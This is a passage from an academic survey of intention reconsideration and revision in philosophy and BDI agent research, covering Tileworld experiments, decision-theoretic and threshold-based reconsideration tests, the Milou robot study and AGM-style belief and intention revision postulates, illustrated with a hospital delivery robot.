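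Bratman's later work supports resolve in cases like this but need not support drinking the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "no-regret condition", under which an agent should consider how it will see things once the plan is over. A saver who gives in repeatedly will regret it in retirement, but someone who took the million dollars and didn't drink the toxin would have nothing to regret. Bratman does not treat the condition as absolute, because regret can be misguided. More recently, he has suggested that the agent may be under rational pressure to change its current preference, so that keeping the plan does not require acting against that preference.

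Richard Holton, like Bratman, thinks that agents need intentions because their time and information are limited. He treats resolutions as intentions that are also meant to withstand temptation. An agent should therefore keep a resolution when tempted, and not reconsider merely because it now prefers something else.

Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, doubts that future-directed intentions need norms of their own. He imagines choosing between equally good holiday destinations, settling on Paris, and buying a non-refundable ticket a few days later. Once he has the ticket, his reasons for going to Paris are clear without any special norm about intentions. Such a norm could make a difference only in the days between deciding and buying, and Tenenbaum argues that even then there is no requirement to keep an intention simply because one has it. He compares intentions with beliefs, which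 he thinks rational agents keep because they still have the evidence for them, not because of a separate duty to keep them. The only norm his argument does not rule out is one against reconsidering too readily, which rests on the limits of agents like us, and he is sceptical of that too.

Tenenbaum, writing with Diana Raffman, also questions whether resisting temptation requires a plan. Someone with an important memo to write might start surfing the web. No single extra second online determines whether he finishes the memo, but enough of them will prevent him from finishing. He needs to stop in good time, but not necessarily at a moment he chose in advance. Similarly, a robot pausing at the charger could leave at any point that still allowed it to arrive by noon. This works only if its estimate of the remaining time is roughly correct.

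### A changed preference or a discovered mistake

Partway through a plan, an agent may find that something else looks better. Resolve is useful if the agent foresaw this change and planned to withstand it, but harmful if the agent has learned that its plan rests on a mistake.

One way to tell whether a change is a reason to reconsider a plan is to ask what the agent would have planned at the outset if it had known what it knows now. Suppose a robot is making a delivery to ward 3. If it had known that it would want to stop at the charger, it would still have planned to deliver, so that desire is no reason to give up the errand. If it had known that its battery could not last as far as the ward, it would have planned to recharge first, so a low battery reading on the way is a reason to reconsider.

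The toxin case shows how this test works with a smaller mistake. Suppose you learn after receiving the money that you were wrong about the illness and it lasts a week. If M is greater than 7T, you would have accepted the deal anyway, so a resolute chooser has no new reason to refuse the drink. Someone who rejects resolute choice will refuse it however long the illness lasts. The test identifies which changes undermine the original plan, but not whether a sound plan can require an act that no longer does any good.

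It is often hard to tell whether changed circumstances justify abandoning a plan, because temptation can distort beliefs as well as preferences. A marathon runner resolves to keep going when her legs hurt. At mile 20 her knee hurts, and she begins to think she has injured it. She would not have planned to run on a damaged knee, so if the belief is true, she should stop. But she also very much wants to stop, and that desire may have produced the belief. Bratman's exception for agents with a special reason to distrust their own judgement could apply here, but if she uses it too freely, she will ignore a real injury.

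The robot could face the same difficulty if a learning component estimated its remaining charge and had learned to give low estimates near chargers. Its program would report these as new evidence, which in one sense they would be. A second gauge that does not use the learned estimate would help. So would comparing readings taken at different distances from a charger, since a battery that is really low should stay low when the robot drives away. The runner could ask a roadside medic, who does not share the runner's wish to stop.

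Sometimes an agent has no independent way to check whether it has a reason to change its plan. Suppose a law student expects to be bored and resolves to finish her degree anyway, but in her second year she hates the work. This may be the boredom she prepared for, or it may be evidence that she was wrong about what she wanted from a career. She cannot decide by asking what she would have planned if she had known about the feeling, because the answer depends on which of these it is. Waiting until after the exams may help, since a passing mood should fade, but a dislike that lasts all summer could still be either.

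## Deciding when to reconsider: rules and experiments

An agent that can't be sure whether its plan rests on a mistake still has to decide whether to reconsider it. In Bratman's two-level account, the agent relies on habits that work well in the long run. A programmer has to write such a habit as an explicit test, and since about 1990 computer scientists have compared several of these tests, mostly in a simulated world called Tileworld.

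### A test that costs less than deliberation

Suppose the hospital robot takes a minute to deliberate (weigh its options and choose one). During its errand, ten requests arrive that clash with the delivery. If the robot deliberates about each request, it spends ten minutes. If it first applies a one-second test that lets one request in ten through, it spends ten seconds on testing and a minute on deliberation.

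If deliberating about an option takes time D, testing it first takes time t, and only a fraction f of options pass the test and go on to deliberation, the average time per option is t + fD. The test saves time only if t < (1 − f)D. A test that took a minute would leave the robot worse off than having no test.

A test that takes little computation will sometimes be wrong. Cariani points out that if the test always predicted the outcome of deliberation, the agent would not need to deliberate. The test may lead the agent to reconsider a decision that it then confirms, which wastes time, or to keep a decision that it would have changed. In *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (1999), Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues describe an optimal agent as one that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions.

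Bratman, Israel and Pollack called the test a filter override in their 1988 architecture. The filter discards options that clash with the agent's plans, and the override sends a clashing option to deliberation anyway if it deserves attention. The robot would still ignore the request to tow laundry, but its override might let through a request to take a defibrillator to ward 5. The robot would then weigh the two errands and might still choose the medicine.

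Bratman and his co-authors did not specify what should trigger the override. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette noted that an agent may not need a separate filter if its deliberation is very simple. Cariani replies that deliberation is demanding in many ordinary tasks, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation.

### Scores and thresholds in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 as an abstract model of a robot delivering messages around an office. An agent moves around a square grid that contains obstacles, tiles and holes. It pushes tiles into a hole and earns the hole's points once every square of the hole is filled. Holes appear and disappear while the agent works, so its target may vanish or a better one may appear nearby.

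Their override compares only scores. The agent reopens its choice of hole if

score of the new hole − score of the current hole > v

where v is a threshold that the designer sets. An agent with a high v keeps almost every plan. A negative v lets through some holes that are worth less than the current one, and a v of minus infinity lets through everything.

When the agent deliberates, it can simply choose the hole with the highest score. Alternatively, it can calculate a "likely value" for each hole:

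likely value = score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs, added up)

Suppose hole A is worth 12 points and is 4 steps away, and the two tiles it needs are 1 and 3 steps from it. Its likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6) = 1. Hole B is worth 6 points and is 1 step away, and the one tile it needs is 1 step from it. Its likely value is 6 ÷ (1 + 2) = 2, so B is the better choice.

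With v set at 5, the override can lead to both kinds of mistake about these holes. If the agent is working on B when A appears, the difference in scores is 6, so the agent deliberates and then stays with B. If it is working on A when B appears, the difference is −6, so it ignores a hole that it would have switched to. Setting v below −6 would make the agent deliberate about B, but also about many holes that are not worth the time.

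Pollack later acknowledged another weakness of the original Tileworld. It gave agents very little to deliberate about, because a hole earned the same points however the agent filled it, and filling holes was the agent's only kind of goal.

### How often to replan

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, began with a rule based on time instead of scores. They simplified Tileworld by removing the tiles, so that an agent fills a hole by reaching it. Their agent knows the current state of the whole grid without using time or resources to observe it, and its plan for reaching a hole is always correct.

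They compared a cautious agent that replans after every step, one that replans after four steps, and a bold one that replans only when it has finished its plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved. They varied how long the agent takes to plan and how fast the world changes relative to the agent.

Suppose a hole is 10 steps away and making a plan takes as long as two steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives in the time it takes to walk 12 steps. The agent that replans every four steps makes three plans and needs 16, and the cautious agent makes ten and needs 30. But if the hole vanishes after three steps, the bold agent walks the remaining seven steps to an empty square.

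The bold agent did best in worlds that changed slowly, because it wasted no time on replanning, and the cautious agent did best in worlds that changed very quickly.

Kinny and Georgeff then tried agents that react to events. A bold agent that also replans as soon as its target vanishes did better than the more cautious agents at every rate of change they tested. This is probably because the cautious agent had benefited in fast-changing worlds mainly from noticing that its target had gone. A bold agent that watches for this one event gets most of that benefit without making a new plan at every step. Cariani's summary of the experiments omits this result, although it supports his view that an agent should reconsider because something relevant has changed, not because time has passed.

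In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison using an actual filter and a richer Tileworld. Her agent has to refuel and can build stockpiles of tiles. Tiles and holes have shapes, and the agent earns more if they match, so it has more to think about. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The degrees of commitment ranged from seldom reconsidering before finishing a plan to stopping to consider every change the agent perceived.

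The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest, scores varied widely from run to run, because an agent could sometimes complete every task it was given. In the fastest, both agents completed only a few tasks.

The advantage of commitment first grew with the rate of change, then peaked and shrank. Pollack explains this by two effects that grow as the world changes faster. New options arrive more often and leave less time to respond, so an agent gains more by not thinking about them. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more each time it ignores a good opportunity.

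Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate at which the least committed agent did better. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but a filter with an override ties an agent to its plan less tightly than a rule that forbids replanning until the plan is finished.

### Deliberation as an action with a value

An agent could also decide whether to think in the same way as it decides what to do, by comparing the value of the alternatives. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s. On their account, the agent always has a default action that it could perform immediately. Deliberation is useful only if it leads the agent to a better action, so its estimated value is

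value of deliberating = expected improvement in the action − cost of the time spent

The agent deliberates if this value is positive and otherwise performs the default action. Suppose the hospital robot is about to join the queue for the main lift and could spend a minute looking for another route. If it has a 30 per cent chance of finding one that saves five minutes, the expected improvement is a minute and a half, so it should look. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected improvement is half a minute, so it should join the queue.

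Calculating these values exactly could take longer than the deliberation itself. Russell and Wefald therefore have the agent evaluate only one step of thinking at a time, as if it would act immediately afterwards.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, built this method into a BDI program. Their default action is the next step of the agent's current plan, and the only alternative is to deliberate about its intentions. In Tileworld, they use distances as rough estimates of the two values. The agent keeps moving if

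distance to the intended hole < average distance ÷ new holes

and deliberates otherwise. The average distance is from the agent to every square of the grid. "New holes" is the number of holes that have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated. The agent does not count them but estimates the number from how fast the world changes.

Suppose the intended hole is 10 steps away and the average distance is 7, which is about right near the middle of the 20-by-20 grid. In the experiments, a new hole appeared on average every 150 ticks of the world's clock. If the clock ticks 75 times per step the agent takes, the agent expects a new hole every two steps. After one step, it is 9 steps from its target and expects half a new hole. Since 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 is more than 9, it keeps moving. After two steps, it is 8 steps away and expects one new hole. Since 7 ÷ 1 = 7 is less than 8, it deliberates.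 If the clock ticked only 15 times per step, the agent would reach its target without deliberating.

The agent's position also matters. A hole that opens at random will probably be further from an agent in a corner of the grid. The average distance from there is almost 13, so the agent in the faster world would still keep moving after two steps.

Dividing by the number of new holes is harder to justify. If the ratio is meant to estimate the distance to the nearest new hole, it falls too quickly as the number of holes grows. With four new holes, it gives less than 2 steps for an agent in the middle of the grid, but the nearest of four randomly placed holes would be about 4 steps away on average.

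Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one in 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. The bold agent was more effective than the cautious one when the world's clock ticked fewer than about 28 times per step, and less effective at faster rates. As planning took longer, the adaptive agent's effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's. When a plan took four time steps, the two were about equally effective, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves.

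The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often when planning was slower. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so its plan goes out of date sooner. But the general formula subtracts a penalty for deliberation time, which should make an agent with a slow planner less likely to deliberate. Their Tileworld rule omits that penalty, so slower planning affects the rule only by increasing the number of new holes the agent expects.

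### A policy for every situation

An agent would not need to reconsider if it had worked out in advance what to do in every possible situation. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model that makes this possible in principle. It lists the possible states of the world and the agent's available actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each next state and the expected immediate reward. Rewards count for less the later they arrive. The solution is a policy that assigns the best action to every state, including states in which the agent's target has just vanished.

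In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons estimate that direct calculation for the simplified Tileworld becomes impractical beyond a grid of about 4 by 4 or 5 by 5, because there are too many states. The agent can be on any of the n² squares of an n-by-n grid, and each square may or may not contain a hole, which gives n² × 2^(n²) states. They calculate that a 4-by-4 grid has 1,048,576 states and a 7-by-7 grid about 10¹⁶. By the same formula, a 20-by-20 grid has about 10¹²³.

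To compare this method with BDI agents on larger grids, Simari and Parsons had to simplify the problem. Some versions of their agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another combined the solutions for four overlapping 4-by-4 grids into a 7-by-7 window that moved with the agent. They tested these versions against an adaptive BDI agent that Schut had programmed.

On the 7-by-7 grid, the version that considered the three nearest holes did best, beating the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan instantly. On the 20-by-20 grid, the BDI agent was far better in slow worlds and never worse in fast ones, although its planning took time. It could consider every hole when choosing a target, while the moving-window agent could see only three squares in each direction. At extreme rates of change, the agents performed about equally because many holes vanished before any agent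 could reach them.

Simari and Parsons call these results preliminary and their approximations "somewhat crude", so better methods might change the result for large grids. Researchers can also combine the models. For example, van Zee and Icard represent Tileworld as a Markov decision process and develop several strategies an agent can use to decide when to reconsider.

A complete policy can still fail if the agent's model is wrong. Simari and Parsons assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, and the policy is optimal only if the listed states and probabilities are correct. If the hospital robot's model overestimated the chance of the lift coming when called, the policy that is optimal under the model might work badly in the hospital.

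### Reacting to what is cheap to know

Cariani wants a test that works for any task, is precise enough to program and takes almost no computation. He argues that each earlier proposal lacks at least one of these.

Comparing scores takes little computation but is too closely tied to Tileworld. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 98 and is heading for a distant hole worth 10 when a hole worth 2 opens beside it. It should go to the nearer hole, but a rule that accepts only higher-scoring holes would discard that option.

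Comparing overall desirability would handle this case, since it covers everything the agent cares about. But deliberation plausibly consists of comparing desirability too, so the test would take nearly as much computation as the deliberation it was supposed to save. A minor problem is that desirability, like temperature, has no natural unit, so the designer has to set the threshold relative to a scale.

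Cariani also doubts that the adaptive agent's two distances are good estimates of the value of acting and of deliberating. The distances leave out, for example, how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are. He sees little reason to describe the comparison as reasoning about reasoning, because the agent only runs a simple check on its surroundings.

His own proposal keeps the simple check and makes it general. The desirability of an option depends on various features, which he calls determinants. In Tileworld, these include a hole's points and its distance. Some are known determinants, which the agent knows, or can reliably estimate, at almost no cost. The agent reopens a decision if a new option is much better than the current one in at least one of them:

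dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current option) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ measures how good an option is on feature i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that feature. The agent compares the new option only with its current answer to the same question. For example, it compares a new hole with the hole it has chosen, not with its plan to refuel. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only feature.

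Suppose the hospital robot is heading for the main lift, where six people are waiting, and a display shows that nobody is waiting for the goods lift. If its threshold for queues is four people, it reconsiders which lift to take. It calculates only then whether the longer route to the goods lift would cancel the benefit. The initial test leaves out the goods lift's reliability if the robot would have to query a slow database to learn it.

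In the race to 100 points, a hole worth 2 is not an improvement in points, and it may not be close enough to meet the distance threshold. Cariani solves this by treating progress towards the target as a separate feature. But the designer must have thought of that feature beforehand, so the general formula still relies on knowledge of the task.

The proposal can also trigger reconsideration too often. Suppose the robot checks ten features, and an ordinary option has a 5 per cent chance of passing the threshold for each. If the chances are independent, about 40 per cent of ordinary options will pass at least one threshold. Raising the thresholds reduces this percentage but makes the robot miss more options that are slightly better in every respect and much better overall. Cariani reports no experiments and says simulations comparing his proposal with the alternatives are urgently needed.

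Kinny and Georgeff's most successful rule only partly fits his formula. When the target vanishes, its value falls to zero, so any other hole that is worth enough will pass the threshold. If there is no other hole, nothing passes, and under the formula the agent has no reason to stop walking towards an empty square. Bratman requires an agent to reconsider an intention it believes it cannot carry out, even when there is no alternative, so a designer would have to add this requirement as a separate rule.

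### Agents that can be wrong

Kinny and Georgeff's experiments show how often an agent should replan when it has free access to the true state of the grid each time it does so. The agent's plan could go out of date, but its beliefs about the grid could not be false, so the results don't show how an agent should deal with incorrect information.

This limits what they imply for the hospital robot. If it is waiting at a broken lift because it relies on a false status feed, replanning more often only uses more resources unless the robot also checks something other than the feed, such as whether the lift doors have opened in the last five minutes.

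Replanning when the target vanishes is also less attractive if the agent can be wrong about whether it has vanished. Suppose a sensor checks the target after each step and wrongly reports it missing 2 per cent of the time. Over a 20-step trip, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33 per cent. If the agent acts only on two missing reports in a row, the chance falls below 1 per cent, but the agent responds one step later when the target really has gone. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Checking again does not help a robot that reads an old "out of service" sign, because it will get the same wrong answer each time.

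Schut and Wooldridge's agent uses a rule that depends on how fast the world changes, and it could be wrong about that rate too. They assumed that the agent knows the rate and that the rate stays constant. If the agent believed that the clock ticked 15 times per step when it actually ticked 75 times, it would walk all 10 steps to its target before deliberating. With the correct figure, it would have deliberated after two steps. They suggested that future agents could learn the rate from experience.

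In a study published in 2000, Schut and Wooldridge varied how much information the agent has and how reliably its actions work. Simari and Parsons mistakenly credit Kinny and Georgeff with varying these conditions. For their later adaptive agent, Schut and Wooldridge returned to a world that the agent could see completely and in which its actions always had the same effects.

In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice* (2000), Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues tested reconsideration on a simulated robot with noisy sonar and some error in its estimate of its own position. The robot, Milou, works in a food factory, where it has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. A navigation system plans each route and steers, and a BDI program decides where to go next.

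Ten times a second, the navigation system calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the degree of satisfaction, which typically depends on how close the robot is to its destination. The other is the degree of adequacy, which measures how well the current route plan suits the goal. Adequacy falls if the route is difficult, a precondition of the plan turns out to be false, or the robot's steering behaviours conflict. The BDI program reconsiders when satisfaction rises or adequacy drops.

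Milou first heads for room A, believing that the main door is open. After about 20 seconds, its sonar detects that the door is closed, and adequacy drops to 0. The navigation system finds another route to A through a cluttered corridor, but its adequacy is only 0.2. Because this is low, the BDI program switches to visiting room B first.

After visiting B, Milou tries the main door of room A again and finds it still closed. Adequacy drops once more, and the program reconsiders. A is now the only room left to visit, so the program keeps the intention and sends Milou through the corridor. Afterwards, Milou finds the main door open and reaches the laboratory.

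The test for reconsidering takes little computation because the BDI program only has to monitor two numbers that the navigation system calculates anyway. These numbers also provide more information than a report of success or failure, since the corridor makes room A difficult to reach but not impossible. Parsons and colleagues had added a short delay to the adequacy signal in the 1999 version so that the navigation system could try to solve a problem before the BDI program intervened.

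However, the evidence is a single simulated run with one closed door, and Parsons and colleagues did not compare their method with any other. In 1999 they called the work a feasibility study. They also pointed out that the BDI program could not recognise new opportunities, such as an open door that offered a shortcut.

Milou went back to the closed door because the navigation system does not keep information about closed doors for long. Forgetting is reasonable if doors usually open again soon, but it prevents the robot from learning that a particular door is nearly always closed. If the robot recorded when it last found each door closed, it could estimate whether a second attempt was worth the trip.

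The two numbers can also be wrong, because the navigation system calculates them from its own map and sensors. If the factory moved the crisps to a room that was not on the map, both numbers would still be high when Milou reached the old collection point, and the BDI program would move on to its next intention.

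## Revising beliefs and intentions together

A test for reconsideration can show an agent when to think again, but it doesn't answer Cariani's revision question, which is what to change. When the robot learns that the lift is broken, it may also have to change other beliefs and some of its intentions. Logicians have had a standard theory of belief revision since 1985. Computer scientists have extended it to intentions, but they disagree about how much of a plan an agent should keep after bad news.

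### Changing beliefs as little as possible

The AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, sets conditions on any rational change of belief. Roughly, an agent should accept the new information, keep its beliefs consistent, and otherwise change as little as possible.

In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) use a version of the theory by Katsuno and Mendelzon, which expresses everything an agent believes as a single formula, ψ. If φ is the new information and ψ ∘ φ is the revised belief, the conditions are:

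- R1: ψ ∘ φ implies φ.
- R2: If φ is consistent with ψ, then ψ ∘ φ is equivalent to ψ ∧ φ.
- R3: If φ is consistent, then so is ψ ∘ φ.
- R4: Replacing ψ or φ with an equivalent formula makes no difference.
- R5 and R6: If φ′ is consistent with ψ ∘ φ, then learning φ and φ′ together has the same result as learning φ and then simply adding φ′.

Suppose the robot believes that the main lift is running and that a porter is on duty, and then learns that the lift has stopped. It must accept this and give up its old belief about the lift. The conditions don't settle whether it should still believe that a porter is on duty.

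Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a method of revision meets all six conditions exactly when it works by ranking. The agent ranks every way the world might be by plausibility, with those that fit its current beliefs at the top. When it learns φ, it adopts the most plausible possibilities in which φ is true. If the robot finds "lift stopped, porter on duty" more plausible than "lift stopped, no porter", it keeps its belief that a porter is on duty. If it thinks porters are usually called away when the lift fails, it drops its belief that one is on duty. The agent's own ranking therefore determines which change counts as smallest, and the theory does not cover where the ranking comes from or whether it is any good.

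### Beliefs that depend on intentions

An agent holds some beliefs about the future only because it intends to act. The robot believes the medicine will be in ward 3 by noon because it plans to take it there. If its program stored this belief with all the others, the news that the lift is broken might not change it, since a broken lift does not contradict a delivery by noon. The robot could then lose its only plan and still expect the medicine to arrive.

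A planner can go wrong by treating a belief that depends on its own plan as an ordinary fact. In McDermott's story of Little Nell, the rescuer plans to save Nell, concludes that she will be safe, and drops the plan because it seems unnecessary. Without the plan, he no longer expects her to be safe, so he plans the rescue again, and the cycle repeats without end.

Van Zee and colleagues avoid both mistakes by separating two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs are about what is possible or inevitable however the agent acts, for example that the robot could take the lift. Weak beliefs are what follows from the strong beliefs if the agent also does everything it intends. With SB for the strong beliefs, I for the intentions and Cn for "all the consequences of", the definition is:

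WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

Here (a, t) is the intention to do action a at time t, and do(a)ₜ means that the agent does a at time t. A planner uses only the strong beliefs to determine whether a rescue or a delivery is needed.

Weak beliefs can support further intentions, so dropping one intention may require dropping others. Bobby, the household robot in van Zee and colleagues' examples, intends to buy food. It therefore believes that it will be able to cook, and so it intends to cook. If Bobby learns that it has no money, it should drop both intentions and the belief that it will be able to cook.

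### Intentions as calendar entries

The idea of storing intentions as actions with times comes from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who in 2009 proposed treating intention revision as database management. A planner decides what to do, by any method, and enters its observations in one database and its intended actions in another. Each database must stay consistent, both internally and with the other. Shoham later helped turn the idea into Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

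Van Zee and colleagues use three faulty versions of Bobby to show why the times matter. The first always works on its newest instruction, so it abandons a trip for beer to clean the house, then abandons the cleaning to clear snow off a car. The second leaves each task until the last moment, is held up at an open bridge, and finds the shop closed. The third gives every task a fixed time but cannot reschedule, so it starts three hours of cleaning at noon and misses its two o'clock shopping.

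*AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (van Zee and Doder, 2016) summarises three conditions that Shoham set for the databases of beliefs and intentions. If one intended action directly follows another, the effects of the first must not rule out the preconditions of the second. An agent that intends an action must believe that its effects will follow. The agent must also not believe that the action's preconditions will fail, though it need not believe that they will hold.

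The last condition treats a precondition as an assumption. The robot can intend to hand over the medicine in ward 3, and plan what to do afterwards, before it has worked out how to get upstairs. The condition suits an agent with partial plans, but it is weaker than Bratman's norm of means-end coherence, which would eventually require the robot to decide how to get upstairs.

An agent's intentions have to be checked together, because the preconditions of each action can hold even when the agent cannot carry out all of the actions. Van Zee and Doder give the example of a researcher who would like to attend a workshop at time 0 and a conference at time 1, but has the budget for only one of them. If she skips the workshop, she has enough money for the workshop at time 0 and for the conference at time 1. An earlier version of the theory, by Icard, Pacuit and Shoham, required only that all the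 preconditions hold on some path into the future, so it accepted her intention to attend both, even though she attends only one on that path.

The later theory gives each sequence of actions its own precondition. Write pre(a, b)₁ for "the agent can do a at time 1 and then b at time 2", and ◇₀ for "on at least one path from time 0". For a robot that intends to take the lift at time 1 and hand over the medicine at time 2, the coherence condition is:

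Cohere(I) = ◇₀ pre(lift, handover)₁

The intentions are coherent with the strong beliefs if those beliefs are consistent with this formula. If there is a gap between two intended actions, the condition requires only that some choice of actions in the gap would make the whole sequence possible.

Suppose an agent, Bobby, intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, and can afford both only if it robs a bank at time 1. The intentions are coherent, and Bobby's weak beliefs now include the belief that it will rob a bank, though it never intended to. The planner could give Bobby a strong belief that it will never rob a bank, but a later revision might remove that belief. Van Zee and colleagues therefore recommend leaving an action out of the model if the agent should never perform it.

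### What the robot keeps when the lift breaks

A revision has two stages. The agent first revises its strong beliefs by R1 to R6, taking no account of its intentions. Van Zee and colleagues chose this order to prevent wishful thinking, since otherwise an agent could reject bad news because it wanted its plan to work. The agent then adjusts its intentions to fit the new beliefs. If I is the old set of intentions, i is a new intention (which may be empty) and I′ is the result, five postulates apply:

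- P1: I′ is coherent with the strong beliefs.
- P2: If i is coherent with them on its own, I′ contains i.
- P3: If I and i are coherent with them together, I′ contains all of I as well as i.
- P4: I′ contains nothing that was not in I or i.
- P5: The agent could not have kept any more of I and i without losing coherence.

Suppose the robot is in the pharmacy with the medicine at time 0. It intends (lift, 1) and (handover, 2), and then learns that the main lift is broken. With □₀ for "on every path from time 0", the message is:

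φ = □₀ ¬do(lift)₁

On no path does the robot take the lift at time 1. What happens next depends on what the robot believes about other ways up:

| | Before the message | Afterwards, if the goods lift might work | Afterwards, if the robot believes there is no other way up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong belief: it can take the main lift at time 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Intention: take the main lift at time 1 | Yes | No | No |
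| Intention: hand over the medicine at time 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak belief: taking the main lift will bring it upstairs by time 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Weak belief: the nurse will have the medicine at time 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

In both cases, the robot must drop its intention to take the lift, because P1 does not allow an intention that the robot believes it cannot carry out. If the goods lift might work, the intention to make the handover is still coherent on its own, so P5 requires the robot to keep that intention. The robot doesn't need to believe that the goods lift works. But if it believes that there is no other way up, it also believes that the precondition of the handover will fail, so P1 requires it to drop that intention too.

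In the middle case, the robot expects to hand over the medicine but has no reason yet to expect to be upstairs. Van Zee and colleagues defend this kind of optimism by pointing out that people often commit to an action before considering how they will be able to do it. But the database only deletes the lift from its schedule, so the planner has to detect that time 1 is now empty and try the goods lift.

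The wording of the message also matters. In this logic, an action is possible whenever its precondition is true, but it may also be possible when the precondition is false. If the message stated only that the precondition for taking the lift had failed, the robot would have to drop its intention to take the lift. But there could still be a path on which it took the lift, and because of that path it could keep its intention to make the handover, even if it believed that the lift was the only way up.

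A mere possibility is also a weak basis for a plan. The robot keeps the handover even if it thinks the goods lift is almost certainly locked. For future work, Van Zee and colleagues suggest requiring the probability of Cohere(I) to exceed some threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a robot that gave the goods lift a 10 per cent chance of working and knew of no other route would drop the handover and could look for a porter to take over the delivery.

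### What the representation theorem says

Van Zee and colleagues prove a counterpart of Katsuno and Mendelzon's result. A method of revising beliefs and intentions satisfies R1 to R6 and P1 to P5 exactly when it can be described by a plausibility ranking for each possible state of the agent's beliefs and a selection function for each set of intentions. The agent takes from the ranking the most plausible possibilities that fit the new information. The selection function picks the intentions to keep, given the revised beliefs and any new intention.

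The theorem covers only beliefs and intentions up to some fixed time, because no single formula could state all the agent's beliefs about an endless future. The ranking must treat all paths through the same tree of possible futures as equally plausible. Otherwise, news about the world could change the agent's strong beliefs about what it will choose to do.

The theorem shows that the postulates describe a definite class of methods, and a designer can build one by supplying a ranking and a selection function. For intentions, though, it adds little to the postulates, because the conditions on the selection function are P1 to P5 restated for sets of possible worlds. It also provides no basis for choosing one selection function over another. Van Zee and colleagues construct an example function that keeps the new intention first and then goes through the old ones from earliest to latest, keeping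 each one that still fits. When Bobby learns that it can afford either food at time 0 or equipment at time 1, it keeps the intention to buy food. A hospital robot with the same rule would keep a laundry run at time 1 and drop a delivery of medicine at time 2 if it could not do both.

The order in which news arrives can also change the outcome. Suppose you intend to see the dentist and then eat out. You learn that you can't eat after the dentist, and you decide to see a film at the time of the meal. If you take in both at once, P5 leads you to keep the dentist and add the film. If you first take in only the news about eating, you must drop either the dentist or the meal, and the postulates allow you to drop the dentist. The film then replaces the meal, so you have dropped the dentist unnecessarily.

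Under P2, the newest intention always takes priority, even if the agent has to discard all the others. By itself, this would reproduce the fault in the first version of Bobby, which dropped each task as soon as it received another. Van Zee and colleagues assume something outside the database has already decided that the new intention is worth having, so an agent that uses their theory still needs a good test for when to reconsider its intentions.

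### Dropping a plan that still works

Under P3, an agent keeps its plan if the plan is still coherent after new information arrives, however good the alternatives are. In *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010), the agent instead looks for the best set of intentions after every change. The benefit of a set of intentions is the value of the set of desires it would satisfy minus the cost of its set of actions. The agent must also believe that it can carry out every action it intends.

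Suppose the delivery is worth 100, and it costs the robot 5 to take the main lift, 15 to take the goods lift and 5 to hand over the medicine. Its original plan, using the main lift, has a benefit of 90. When the main lift breaks, a robot that believes it can use the goods lift switches to a plan with a benefit of 80, without waiting for a separate planner. If it is not sure that it can use the goods lift, it is not allowed to intend to use it, and trying to hand over the medicine from the ground floor would cost 5 and achieve nothing. It therefore drops both original intentions, whereas van Zee and colleagues' robot would keep the intention to hand over the medicine.

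The agent may also abandon a plan when nothing has gone wrong. In Grant and colleagues' main example, a man in Paris plans to visit a colleague in London. He will take a taxi to the airport, have a good meal there, and fly. This would satisfy desires worth 1,100 at a cost of 590, for a benefit of 510. Then his colleague promises him dinner at a fine restaurant. He can now take the bus, eat a takeaway on the way, and still have a good meal in London, which satisfies the same desires at a cost of 540. The benefit rises to 560, so he gives up the taxi, although he could still have taken it.

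Grant and colleagues do limit change. Among equally beneficial sets of intentions, the agent chooses one that shares the most with its old set, and if there is still a tie, the smallest of these. They argue that this makes the agent easier for others to predict. But the rule only breaks ties, so the man would have changed his plan even if the gain had been 1 instead of 50. The benefit also leaves out the effort of searching for a better plan. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether a better set of intentions exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their model does not represent time or allow one intended action to affect whether another is possible.

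They also consider what an agent does when someone orders it to adopt an intention. It might obey only when it would lose nothing by doing so, or it might change its beliefs, costs or desires until the order makes sense. For example, the traveller believes he already has a birthday present for his son, but he gives up that belief when his wife tells him to buy one at the airport, because he trusts her judgement. This is sensible if she knows more than he does, but a mistaken order could give him a false belief in the same way. Van Zee and colleagues rule this out. In their theory a new intention never changes a strong belief, so an agent that believes an order is impossible does not adopt it.

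In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010), an agent keeps its goals but may drop the intentions based on them. It stores all its goals in order of priority, even if they conflict. At every step it goes down the list and chooses each goal that is consistent with what it knows and with the goals it has already chosen. The rest remain on the list as inactive goals.

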